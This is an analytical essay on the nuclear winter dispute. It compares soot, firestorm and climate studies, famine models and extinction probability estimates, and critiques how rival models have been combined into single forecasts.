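Only two cities have burned after a nuclear attack. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki didn't, although the Nagasaki bomb was more powerful. It exploded away from its target, in a city divided by hills. Two cases are weak evidence of how often firestorms form. If we start by treating every frequency as equally likely, one firestorm in two attacks still leaves a 95% range of about 9% to 91%. Even that range assumes the two Japanese cities of 1945 are representative of modern ones, which is doubtful if the Los Alamos argument about concrete rubble is right.

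Between February and August 1945, American bombers burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities, about a third of the area in the India–Pakistan scenario. Hiroshima and Nagasaki produced less than 5% of the smoke, and conventional bombing produced the rest. In *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?* (2018), Robock and Zambri looked for an effect of this smoke in the climate record.

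They first estimated the soot, using much the same formula and values as the 2007 studies. They assumed that half of the soot left after rain reached the stratosphere, which gave about 0.5 Tg. (They print the fuel loading as 1.6 kilograms per square metre, which would give only 0.005 Tg. Getting 0.5 Tg requires 160 kilograms per square metre, or 16 grams per square centimetre, so the printed figure is presumably a slip.) They call the estimate extremely uncertain because the records show which areas burned but not the fuel, the smoke or the height of the plumes.

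That much soot should have cooled the world by 0.1 to 0.2°C. Average land temperatures did fall by about 0.1°C in 1945, but the drop came at the start of the year, before the fires could have put soot into the stratosphere. Robock and Zambri could not use sea temperatures, because ship crews changed how they measured them during the war. In climate models without wartime smoke, the global average temperature typically varies by about 0.12°C from year to year. With that much variation, even a perfectly timed drop of 0.1°C would favour smoke over chance by only about 1.4 to 1.

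Two mountain observatories, in Chile and California, recorded weaker sunlight in 1944 and 1945. The dimming was about half of what Robock and Zambri's estimate of 0.5 Tg of soot should have caused, so they concluded that the estimate was probably too high. They also wrote that their results give no observational support to critics of nuclear winter, which is fair, but the results don't support its proponents either. If almost no soot had reached the stratosphere in 1945, as the Los Alamos simulations might suggest, the temperature record could look the same. If the true amount was several times larger than 0.5 Tg, the missing cooling would instead be evidence against the climate models.

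Even a clear cooling signal would not have settled the fuel question, because a fuel loading of 16 grams with half the soot lofted puts as much soot in the stratosphere as 8 grams with all of it lofted. Telling these cases apart would have required measuring the fuel or the plumes at the time.

### Smoke from wildfires

Satellites and aircraft have observed wildfire smoke much better than anyone observed the smoke of 1945. In August 2017, forest fires in British Columbia set off thunderstorms that carried smoke high into the air, and the smoke rose further into the stratosphere as it absorbed sunlight. Alan Robock, who worked on a study of the event, said in a press release quoted by Common Dreams (2019) that modellers had predicted this self-lofting for smoke from a nuclear war. The observation largely answers the referee who doubted in 2007 that sunlight could lift soot through the stable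 air of the stratosphere.

Robock went further in Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*, citing the study as support for the claim that even a small nuclear war would have dire effects on the climate. The study supports one step of that claim, since the fires put about 0.3 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere. Eco-Business, in *'Small' nuclear war could bring global cooling*, calls this soot, but the figure covers smoke of all kinds, so the amount of black carbon was smaller. Thunderstorms had already lifted the smoke most of the way, and the two camps disagree about whether a burning city would do the same.

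Research on the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 bears more directly on that first stage of the climb. Smoke from those fires rose as high as 16 kilometres, well above model predictions. *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), summarises studies from 2025 and 2026 that compared simulations with satellite images. In these studies, the fire's heat had the largest effect on how high the smoke rose. Moisture released by the burning vegetation also strengthened the storm clouds, and sunlight lifted the smoke further at high altitude.

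The simulated plume height also depended on the size of the model's grid squares. A coarse grid averages the hottest parts of a fire with the cooler ground around them, so the plume comes out too low. The KIT researchers corrected for this by increasing the heat in coarse models, which brought the plumes closer to the satellite images. Modellers of city fires have no such images to check a correction against.

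In *How Sensible Heat Release and Water Vapor Emissions from Fires*, Müller, Senf and Tegen (2026) found an abrupt threshold in their simulations of the Australian fires and similar events. Deep storm clouds formed once a fire heated the air at more than about 50 kilowatts per square metre. Above that threshold, the height of the plume depended mainly on the total heat and moisture from the fire, and less on the balance between them.

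In a rough calculation, the heat that modellers give for Hiroshima, at 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre, comes to about 107 kilowatts per square metre if the fire lasts six hours. At 1 gram it comes to about 7. These figures fall on opposite sides of the 50-kilowatt threshold, which fits the Livermore result that soot stayed low with the smaller fuel loading and reached the stratosphere with the larger one. But the speed of burning matters as much as the amount of fuel, and even 1 gram per square centimetre would pass the threshold if it all burned within about 48 minutes. Some of the heat also escapes as radiation without warming the air, and the threshold comes from wildfires in particular weather, so the figure for a city could be quite different.

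If city fires do have a threshold like this, a country's average fuel loading would be a poor guide to how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. Cities with nearly the same fuel loading might send up almost none or a great deal, depending on which side of the threshold they fall.

Researchers can't get the missing fuel loadings from wildfires, because forests contain different fuel from cities, arranged differently, and no blast has knocked it down first. The smoke is different too. In 1986 the US Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke to improve nuclear winter estimates (Science Musings, 1986). Nobody has made comparable measurements of smoke from burning buildings.

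### The National Academies review

The National Academies' June 2025 review was the most thorough assessment of the evidence in decades. The committee proposed four wars for future modellers to study, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that each country would use about half of its stockpile, whereas some earlier studies had assumed all of it. It also expected a military planner to aim mostly at targets outside cities. If the committee is right, the India–Pakistan scenario, which puts every bomb on a crowded city, may overstate the soot even if its fire modelling is sound.

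The National Academies committee found that the largest physical uncertainties concern the fires and their emissions. It reported that researchers know less about the fuel in cities and industrial areas than in forests, and that how much black carbon urban and industrial fires would emit is highly uncertain. It also called the removal of smoke by rain a major unknown. The committee warned that reasonable assumptions about the particles can lead to "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario", and the papers from Los Alamos and Rutgers fit that description.

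The National Academies committee did not say which of those papers was closer to the truth. Its task was to review research, and it did not estimate the soot or cooling from any of its four war scenarios. Committee members went a little further at the launch. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they said that only the larger wars would be likely to put particles into the stratosphere with global effects, and that the outcome of smaller ones would depend on the context. They had done no new modelling, so this was their interpretation of the same disputed literature.

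The committee's main proposal was a series of model intercomparisons, one for each stage of the chain. In each, several groups would run their own models on identical inputs to find where and why the results differ. Fuel modellers would pass a lower and an upper bound to fire modellers, who would do the same for smoke plume modellers, and so on to crops and food supplies. Because every group at a given stage would start from the same numbers, any disagreement would have to come from their models.

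The Los Alamos team had already made a small comparison of this kind when it put the other camp's 5 Tg of soot into its climate simulation and got similar cooling. Nobody has published a comparison for fires, in which each group would simulate the same city burning in the same weather. That could show whether the Los Alamos model can produce a firestorm at all, but not which model is right about rubble, since every model might share the same mistake. The committee therefore also asked for better data on urban fuel and smoke. But it declined to rank its recommendations, so an agency with money for one project would get little guidance on which to fund.

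### Motives on both sides

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025), a historian at Georgetown University, argues that the dispute has also lasted because conclusions have followed institutional affiliation since the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a nuclear first strike possible. Such a strike would make little sense if its smoke caused famine in the attacking country too.

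Ross also complains that the weapons laboratories don't collaborate with the university groups, despite having far more resources. His most specific evidence is a 2023 talk to the National Academies committee by Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos. When a committee member asked how soot settles out of the air, Dubey moved on to national security and urged scientists to be "very even handed". Ross replies that preferring moderate estimates whatever the observations show is itself a bias. That seems right in general, but one scientist's spoken aside is weak evidence about a laboratory's aims.

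The pattern has at least one large exception among the weapons laboratories. Livermore's 2020 simulations produced cooling much like the Rutgers result when enough fuel burned, and a laboratory determined to dismiss nuclear winter would probably not have published that finding.

Opponents of the theory have long accused its proponents of the same thing. Edward Teller, a Livermore physicist who championed American nuclear strength, called Sagan a "propagandizer". The physicist Fred Singer, in an article for the Independent Institute, described the hypothesis as "politics disguised as science". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) recalls that the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who had no obvious stake in weapons, wrote in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for a lack of scientific integrity.

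Critics had some grounds for suspecting political motives. Sagan (1983) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the findings required cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes a publicity effort around a conference held soon after the American invasion of Grenada in October 1983, before the TTAPS paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December. Robock and Toon have since made their own strategic argument, "self-assured destruction", against relying on a first strike.

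Suspicion of this kind can help a reader decide which assumptions to check. Los Alamos simulated a leafy suburb with very little fuel, and Toon and his colleagues left out a correction for poorer countries that would have at least halved their soot estimate. Both choices fit the suspected biases. But Los Alamos also counted all the burned fuel as soot, which greatly raised its estimate, and Robock and Zambri published a search for cooling that found none. Anyone can check these choices without knowing who funded them, and the amount of plastic and paper in Karachi doesn't depend on the modellers' views on nuclear deterrence. Adjusting both camps' results for bias would leave the range of soot estimates about as wide as before.

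### What is under way

The United Nations has started a new assessment of the effects of nuclear war, its first since 1988. According to Ross, the General Assembly voted for it in December 2024, when China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour and the United States abstained. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, describes a group of 21 scientists who are to report to the General Assembly in 2027. Their remit includes the climate, public health and the world economy. The work was still under way in early November 2026, when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) introduced a set of papers meant to help bring such findings into policy.

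The panel will probably face the same accusations as everyone else. Its deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. At the panel's first meeting, in 2025, he told reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. The panel had not yet assessed any evidence, and extinction is a far stronger claim than either group of modellers has established.

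In the United States, the National Academies wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration to coordinate the work on urban fuel. That agency oversees Los Alamos and Livermore, so anyone persuaded by Ross would want outside groups closely involved. So far there may be little to coordinate. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announced a lecture by Toon at Stanford University on 13 October, states that no federal agency has developed a research programme and that agencies have avoided doing so for 40 years. Toon is hardly neutral, and the two weapons laboratories have published several studies of their own, but those studies fall short of the broad programme that the committee recommended.

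The announcement lists data that would help. Satellites can now map the types and volumes of buildings worldwide, which would improve estimates of fuel loading. Measurements of smoke from burning buildings could narrow the range for soot yield, and new aircraft data from wildfires could do the same for lofting. None of these data would show how much of a collapsed concrete building burns, or how often a nuclear explosion starts a firestorm.

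## How much do the soot estimates change forecasts of famine and extinction?

In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and nine co-authors, including Robock and Toon, estimated how many people would starve at different levels of soot. They left aside the dispute about fires and calculated how six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 to 150 Tg, would each affect the climate, harvests and national food supplies. Anyone can combine their results with another soot estimate, even one that Xia's team would reject.

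### From soot to calories

A climate model simulated temperature, rainfall and sunlight for 15 years after each war. Crop and fishery models used these results to estimate harvests of maize, rice, wheat and soybeans and the wild catch at sea. Xia's team assumed that harvests of all other crops would fall by the same percentage as these four, and that livestock production would fall in line with the supply of feed. They then added up the food available in each country in the second year, assuming that people had eaten all the stored food in the first.

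With 5 Tg of soot, the air over cropland cools by up to 1.5°C and the four crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 47 Tg, the calorie loss reaches about 50%. With 150 Tg, cropland cools by almost 15°C, and the crops yield about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years.

To estimate deaths from the calories available, the researchers assumed that all international food trade stops. Each country feeds as many of its people as it can at 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to survive on, and gives the rest nothing. The last column of the table shows how many of the 6.7 billion people alive in 2010 would get nothing if people ate half of the grain normally fed to livestock.

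| Soot | Weapons | Direct deaths | Change in world food supply | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +13.5% | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −5.7% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17.4% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28.1% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −36.7% | 2.5 billion |
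| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77.1% | 5.3 billion |

The best-known result is that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, repeats both numbers. The 2 billion estimate is for wars with 250 or 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each. In the war that Los Alamos and Rutgers have argued about, with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, 255 million people could die.

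### Who gets the food

In the top row of the table, the world has 13.5% more food than before the war because people are eating grain that used to go to animals, but 255 million people have none. They live in countries that import much of their food, and the calculation assumes nobody sells them any.

Xia's team also modelled a halt in trade with no soot and unchanged harvests. The world could then feed only 94.8% of its people, leaving about 350 million without food. This case doesn't divert any grain from livestock, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 255 million, but it shows that the trade assumption alone can produce a famine of this size. A modeller who accepted the Los Alamos soot figures but still assumed that every country would stop exporting food would also predict hundreds of millions of deaths.

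The same model predicts far fewer deaths if countries share their food equally. With 5 Tg of soot, everyone would have enough food for normal physical activity, even if households still wasted a fifth of it. With 16 Tg, everyone would have enough for normal activity if households halved that waste. With 27 Tg, everyone could survive if nobody wasted any food. With 47 Tg, everyone could survive if people also ate all the grain meant for livestock. So the famine estimate for 47 Tg ranges from 2.5 billion deaths to none, depending entirely on what people do with the food.

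With 150 Tg of soot, there would no longer be enough food for everyone, even if it were shared. The most optimistic version of the calculation gives about 1,080 kilocalories per person per day, or 57% of what people need to survive. If that food were used to keep as many people as possible alive, about 2.9 billion would still get none.

This makes soot the most important input to a famine estimate. Somewhere above 50 Tg, mass starvation becomes unavoidable without new sources of food. Below that, the amount of soot determines how much cooperation it would take to prevent a famine, and the number of deaths depends on whether governments cooperate. Full cooperation seems unlikely, because countries ban exports in a crisis, and more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 although the world grew more than enough food. A total and permanent halt to trade also seems unlikely, because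 it would mean that no exporter with a surplus ever sold any of it.

The model also leaves out farmers' ability to switch to hardier varieties or move their crops to warmer regions, which could reduce the losses. It omits fuel and fertiliser shortages and killing frosts, which could increase them. It treats winter wheat as spring wheat, which may understate the losses, since winter wheat grows through the coldest months.

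### Can the food system adapt?

More recent research has concentrated on adaptation. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026) reviews this research for the United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war. Jehn had help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which develops emergency foods and so has some stake in the findings. The options include seaweed, simple greenhouses, protein from microbes grown in tanks, and moving crops to places where the new climate suits them. A 2024 study by Morgan Rivers and colleagues concluded that such measures, with continued trade and food aid, could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths, even in a severe nuclear winter.

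People need other nutrients as well as calories, so *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) looked for balanced diets people could make from these foods after a war that sent 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. The paper lists the condition of industry, energy supplies and trade among its main uncertainties.

Those conditions are the weakest part of the optimistic case. Jehn cites research that found severe disruption to the food trade even after smaller nuclear wars. Another study he cites found that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, partly in addition to the losses from cooling. Xia's team calculated a 7% loss from cooling with 5 Tg of soot, so a complete loss of supplies could do far more damage than the weather. The world also stores only about nine months' worth of food, so new sources would have to expand quickly.

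Another, more basic gap is that nobody has calibrated a crop model for the dim light of a nuclear winter, although researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED have begun growing plants under those conditions.

The adaptation studies make a good case that feeding everyone is physically and technically possible, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely it is. Jehn says no research yet explains what would make cooperation more or less likely after a nuclear war, and he points to the rice crisis of 2007–08, when trade restrictions spread on a much smaller scale. For now, anyone who estimates famine deaths has to guess how likely cooperation is.

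### Three estimates of soot and famine

Working for the research group Rethink Priorities in 2019, Luisa Rodriguez built one of the first models to put probabilities on the whole chain. She accepted the Rutgers group's account of how cities burn but questioned its assumptions about what countries would target. She expected a war between the United States and Russia to begin with attacks on missile silos and bases, which mostly stand among fields and grassland. Such land holds at most 0.55 grams of fuel per square centimetre, compared with 12 to 18 grams in Russian and American cities. She estimated that about 30 Tg of smoke would enter the atmosphere, with a 90% range of roughly 14 to 68 Tg.

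Her first version had given a central estimate of 20 Tg. After readers commented, she corrected three errors in her formulas, allowed for several bombs hitting the same large city, and counted bases close to towns. The central estimate rose by half, and the chance of more than 50 Tg, her threshold for a severe nuclear winter, rose from just under 1% to about 11%. Fairly small corrections to a central estimate can change the odds of the most severe outcomes more than tenfold, and those outcomes matter most for extinction.

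Even 11% may be too low, because Rodriguez multiplied the smoke from burning cities by the chance that anyone would attack them, which averages wars that burn cities with wars that don't. She put the chance that the United States would attack Russian cities at between 5% and 59%. If it did, she expected about 49 Tg from those cities and roughly another 9 Tg from military targets in both countries. Modeling the two kinds of war separately would probably put more of them above 50 Tg.

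Rodriguez expected the resulting famine to kill 5.5 billion people, or about 70% of humanity. She drew a curve through the few published estimates and called the result extremely speculative. Xia's later figures imply about 1.6 billion deaths for 30 Tg of soot, even with no trade, which is about a quarter of the population in that study. At the top of Rodriguez's soot range, they imply about 3.1 billion. Much of her death toll therefore came from her famine curve, which no finding about soot would have corrected.

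Stan Pinsent's model bases its range of soot estimates on the dispute between Los Alamos and Rutgers. He took a Los Alamos figure for the India–Pakistan war and reduced it to allow for soot that never reaches the stratosphere, which gave 0.0044 Tg. He used this as his 5th percentile, meaning a 5% chance of less soot, and the Rutgers figure of 5 Tg as his 95th. He then fitted a lognormal distribution, which is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, to these two values. Finally, he scaled the result up to wars of more than 100 detonations involving the United States or Russia, with about 30% of the weapons hitting cities.

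In this model, about 80% of such wars cool the land by less than 1°C, and only 1% cool it by 4°C or more. Pinsent put the chance of a war of this size at around 10% per century. He estimated that famine from nuclear cooling kills an average of 75,000 people a year, or roughly 75 million per war. Rodriguez's figure is more than 70 times higher. Her harsher famine curve accounts for perhaps a factor of three, and most of the rest comes from the soot estimates and from Pinsent's assumption that countries would often keep trading.

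Pinsent then tried raising only the lower end of his range, from 0.0044 to 0.5 Tg. The predicted cooling changed far more than when he limited the model to wars with at least 1,000 detonations. His description of the curve is precise enough to work out why:

| Range for the India–Pakistan war | Median soot | Average soot | Chance of more than 1 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0044 to 5 Tg | 0.15 Tg | 0.7 Tg | 19% |
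| 0.5 to 5 Tg | 1.6 Tg | 1.9 Tg | 74% |

Both rows have the same upper end, but raising the lower end from 0.0044 to 0.5 Tg raises the median elevenfold, because the median of a lognormal curve depends equally on both ends. Pinsent's reassuring result therefore depends heavily on the lower end of 0.0044 Tg. That much extra soot would have little effect on harvests, but changing the lower end affects the estimated probability of 3 or 4 Tg. Whether two rival models should set the two ends of one curve is a separate question.

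The lowest of these estimates comes from Vasco Grilo, who took the 180 Tg that Toon and his colleagues had published for a large war and divided it by 191, which left 0.94 Tg. That would cool the world by about 0.2°C, too little to cause a famine. The divisor came from Bean, the pseudonymous author of the military blog Naval Gazing, who had listed six ways in which he thought the Rutgers group had exaggerated:

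- too many warheads, by a factor of 1.5
- targets chosen for how well they burn, by a factor of 2
- Hiroshima as the typical city, by a factor of 2
- cities as flammable as those of the 1940s, by a factor of 1 to 2
- a burned area that grows in proportion to a bomb's yield, by a factor of 2 to 3
- too much soot reaching the stratosphere, by a factor of 4 to 13

Grilo multiplied the midpoints and said at the time that he hadn't checked the claims behind them. Only the last factor draws on the Los Alamos simulations, and it alone would reduce 180 Tg of soot to between 14 and 45 Tg. Xia's figures imply between about 800 million and 2.4 billion deaths in that range if there is no trade. A negligible famine also requires the other five corrections, with all of them lowering the estimate.

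David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, disputed several of them in a reply to Bean. He noted that most American buildings are suburban houses, which are still built of wood. If bombs burned a smaller area, he added, sparsely built places would be spared first, so soot would fall by less than the area did. He also argued that the area in which a bomb's heat starts fires does grow almost in proportion to its yield, at least in clear air. If he is right, that point alone lowers the divisor from 191 to about 76 and raises the soot to 2.4 Tg. His own median estimate for a full-scale war was about 30 Tg, close to Rodriguez's. In a later, more detailed analysis, Grilo estimated that famine would kill 1.16 times as many people as the weapons themselves.

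Soot estimates for a large war run from about 1 Tg to 180 Tg, and famine estimates run from almost no deaths to the deaths of most of humanity. No other single input affects the number of people who starve as much, though trade comes close over part of the range.

### Oman's estimate and the Toba eruption

Extinction has to be estimated separately from the death toll, because some people could survive even if almost everyone died. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, asked Luke Oman, who had worked with Robock on the 2007 climate simulations, how likely extinction was. Oman put the chance that 150 Tg of soot would leave no human survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

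Oman based this on the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Indonesia, about 70,000 years ago. It might have affected the climate about as much, and for about as long, as 150 Tg of soot would, and people lived through it. Their ancestors had also survived earlier eruptions of that size. Oman thought humanity's survival would depend mostly on the Southern Hemisphere. He saw a 20–30% chance that a nuclear winter would be materially worse than Toba in the north, but only a 1–5% chance in the south, where people in places such as New Zealand could live by fishing and some farming. If nearly all the extinction risk comes from a winter materially worse than Toba in the south, then by his estimates such a winter would have at most about a 1% chance of killing everyone.

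Our ancestors' survival of eruptions like Toba is weak evidence that the extinction risk from such events is low. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, eruptions of Toba's size happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years, which implies between 5 and 500 of them in 30 million years. If our ancestors survived 500, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 0.6% per eruption, but if they survived only 5, we can rule out almost nothing. Even 500 survivals would fall far short of showing that the risk is 1 in 10,000. The record is also biased, because we could only be here to observe it if our ancestors had survived every eruption.

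ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that people once thought the Toba eruption had nearly wiped out humanity, but that newer evidence makes this unlikely. If the cooling was as severe as Oman assumed, this would suggest that humanity could survive a nuclear winter. But he acknowledged that later papers had found a smaller effect on the climate. In that case, Toba was milder than a nuclear winter would be, and surviving it is weaker evidence that humanity would survive one.

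Oman's figure is therefore mostly a judgement. He said he could be "offbase" and had never made such an estimate before. The two colleagues he asked gave no numbers, but both thought the probability was very low or close to zero. Some of Xia's results also suggest a low probability. In her model, Australia's main crops and sea fish yield 24% more food than usual in the second year after 150 Tg of soot, because cooler weather suits its wheat. The model leaves out killing frosts, so this isn't a safe prediction, but the result is far from a total loss of food.

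### How much of the extinction risk comes from soot?

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a large nuclear war this century, as Pinsent assumed, and suppose that any such war is certain to put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. With Oman's higher figure, the extinction risk for the century is:

10% × 100% × 1 in 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

The middle term, for soot, is already at its maximum, so no discovery about fuel, firestorms or rain could raise the estimate. For a 10% chance of war to produce a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, the chance of extinction given a war would have to be 1%, whatever the amount of soot, which is 100 times Oman's higher figure.

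The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is for existential catastrophe, so part of it may be a permanent collapse with survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that Ord meant his figures to show only "the right order of magnitude". Dividing Ord's figure and the 2022 tournament's extinction forecasts by a 10% chance of war gives numbers to set beside Oman's:

| Source | Chance of extinction given a large war | Risk for the century |
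|---|---|---|
| Oman, lower figure | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Oman, higher figure | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Superforecasters | 0.74% | 0.074% |
| Ord (existential catastrophe) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Nuclear experts | 5.5% | 0.55% |

The tournament's forecasters had their own views on the chance of war, so their rows are only approximate. Even so, the chance of extinction given a war differs by a factor of 5,500 between the top and bottom rows, and Oman's two rows already assume the worst case for soot.

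A low soot forecast can still reduce these estimates. Someone sure that the Los Alamos simulations applied to every city could set the middle term close to zero, which would nearly remove extinction through famine from the calculation. But few people can be that sure. If the Rutgers view means 150 Tg, anyone who gives it a 20% chance of being right has to set the middle term at about 20% or higher. For someone at 20%, settling the dispute could raise the extinction estimate fivefold or remove most of it, which is a large change but much smaller than a factor of 5,500.

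The tournament offers some evidence against this conclusion, because the Forecasting Research Institute saw nuclear winter as a major reason its forecasters disagreed about extinction. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Forecasters also suspected that some of the research was really advocacy for arms control.

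The institute may well be right about its own forecasters, since different views on soot could explain the whole sevenfold gap between the superforecasters and the nuclear experts. But they can't explain why both groups' estimates were so far above Oman's, because he had already assumed 150 Tg of soot. To arrive at estimates as high as theirs, a forecaster has to believe either that the survivors of a severe nuclear winter would be much more likely to die out than Oman thought, or that nuclear war could end humanity in some other way. In a survey of 478 members of the public, the median estimate was higher still, at a 2% chance of extinction through nuclear weapons by 2100.

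### An estimate of 6 in a trillion

Grilo's extinction estimate is far below all of these, at 5.93 in a trillion per year. He got there by multiplying three numbers: a 1.31% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22% chance that this leaves the world without enough food, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage kills everyone. The product is about 5.5 in 10 billion. He then took the geometric mean of that and a much lower figure from the history of deaths in war, which made the result about 90 times smaller. (A geometric mean is the midpoint of two numbers on a logarithmic scale.)

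The soot dispute affects the 4.22%, Grilo's probability that any use of a nuclear weapon would cause a worldwide food shortage. He calculated that such a shortage would take at least 84 Tg of soot if food were shared equally and none were wasted. Raising the 4.22% to 100% would increase the product of his three numbers only 24-fold, whereas using 1% for the last step would increase it 10,000-fold.

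That last step is also the weakest. Grilo chose one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. One reader objected that this is the risk in an ordinary year, while the calculation requires the risk in a year when most of the food has gone. Using the ordinary figure implies that a nuclear war would add nothing to the normal risk of extinction. Grilo answered that people are in a similar position to other mammals only when food runs short, since they normally produce far more than they need. This doesn't justify the number, because a typical mammal species isn't facing a worldwide famine.

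Another critic argued more generally that if you think there is a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001%, your overall estimate can't be lower than 0.0001%, even if you think the risk is otherwise practically zero. Grilo can only arrive at a few in a trillion if he is almost certain that no plausible model gives a much higher figure. He replied that being hard to model doesn't make an event likely, since the human body is complicated too and nobody grows to be 10 metres tall. But we know the limits of human height from observing billions of people, and we have no such record for large nuclear wars. The critic's argument seems stronger, although it only shows that Grilo's number is too low and doesn't support any particular higher one.

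### Collapse and what might follow

Shulman agrees with Grilo about direct extinction. He puts its probability well below 0.1% by 2100 and thinks Ord's figure is too high. But he objects to using that probability to measure how much nuclear war threatens humanity's future. A war that ruined the United States, Europe and Russia could wreck international cooperation. It could also lead to the release of states' secret biological weapons when few countries could defend themselves. It might leave a dictatorship in control of the most advanced AI, with the power to make its rule permanent. Shulman considers these dangers much larger than extinction through famine, and he points out that they don't depend on an extreme nuclear winter.

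Grilo doubts the last of them. He wouldn't be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to a permanent AI dictatorship this century was below 1 in 100 million, and he asked what evidence there was that a war would release hidden biological weapons. Shulman thinks a permanent dictatorship is a real possibility. Neither has a model of it, although it affects the estimate more than any other part and has been studied the least.

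The indirect effects of nuclear war can differ greatly in size. A nuclear war would damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 5 Tg of soot would lead to up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century. With 150 Tg, there would be fewer skin cancer deaths than normal, because the soot would block much of the sunlight at first. Both estimates ignore famine deaths, and the effect of the extra ultraviolet light on crops is still unknown. The 75,000 deaths equal about 0.03% of the 255 million people left without food in the 5 Tg case.

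Soot matters more if the danger is a lasting collapse of civilisation. Denkenberger has suggested ways in which a famine that spares some people could still end in extinction. Refugees might overwhelm New Zealand, which many people regard as one of the safest places. Survivors who had to hunt and gather might not know how, and today's hunter-gatherers store little food. Research on New Zealand has mostly examined whether the country could survive alone, which is easier than surviving with millions of new arrivals. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023), for example, assumed that New Zealand lost all trade, even with Australia, and looked for crops that could feed it.

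Others are more hopeful about recovery because they expect survivors to keep the most important basic skills and relearn the rest fairly quickly. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins take a middle position. They think a nuclear war would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats, such as an approaching asteroid, but that it would be very hard for even several disasters at once to kill every human.

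An example with invented numbers shows how much soot could change an estimate that includes all this. Suppose a large war has a 1% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects just by destroying states, and a severe famine would add another percentage point. Going from no soot to a certainty of 150 Tg then doubles the risk. Replacing the first 1% with a figure that people actually defend changes the estimate much more. Denkenberger and his colleagues have used models in which a full-scale nuclear war reduces the value of the long-term future by 7% or 24%. Grilo thinks both numbers are too high, mainly because he expects humanity to recover, and learning more about burning cities won't show whether he is right.

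## How should rival models be combined into one estimate?

Pinsent drew one smooth curve between two estimates of soot from the India–Pakistan war, a Los Alamos figure of 0.0044 Tg and the Rutgers figure of 5 Tg. Someone else could instead assign weights to two possibilities and work out the consequences of each separately: either bombed cities burn as firestorms and put several teragrams of soot into the stratosphere, or they don't and almost none gets there.

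The two methods differ most over middle values. Pinsent's curve implies about a 41% chance of a value between 0.05 and 0.5 Tg, although both teams' figures lie outside that range. It gives only about a 9% chance of more than 2.5 Tg, which is half the Rutgers figure. Someone who thinks the Rutgers group is as likely to be right as wrong would put the chance of more than 2.5 Tg near 50% and see very little chance of a middle value.

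The result also depends on how the modeller draws the curve. Grilo fitted a similar curve to his own adjusted versions of the two teams' results, which were 68 times apart. Its average was 13% above the higher result, because a very wide lognormal curve has a long upper tail that pulls up the average. Pinsent's curve originally had a 1% chance of more than 21 Tg, which he thought would cause impossible amounts of cooling, so he cut the curve off at both ends. His average is 0.7 Tg, or 14% of his higher figure.

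### Is a firestorm a yes-or-no question?

Mike Hinge, who has written a long review of the evidence on nuclear winter, objected to Pinsent's curve. He thought the two teams' soot figures differ mainly because only the Rutgers group expects firestorms, so it makes little sense to blend them. An average of 0.7 Tg, he said, leans heavily towards there being no firestorms. He wanted Pinsent to estimate the chance of firestorms first and use that to weight the soot. He also distrusted the Los Alamos model because it couldn't reproduce the plume over Hiroshima, which he said had reached the stratosphere. (His own review is more cautious, and has the plume reaching at least the upper troposphere.)

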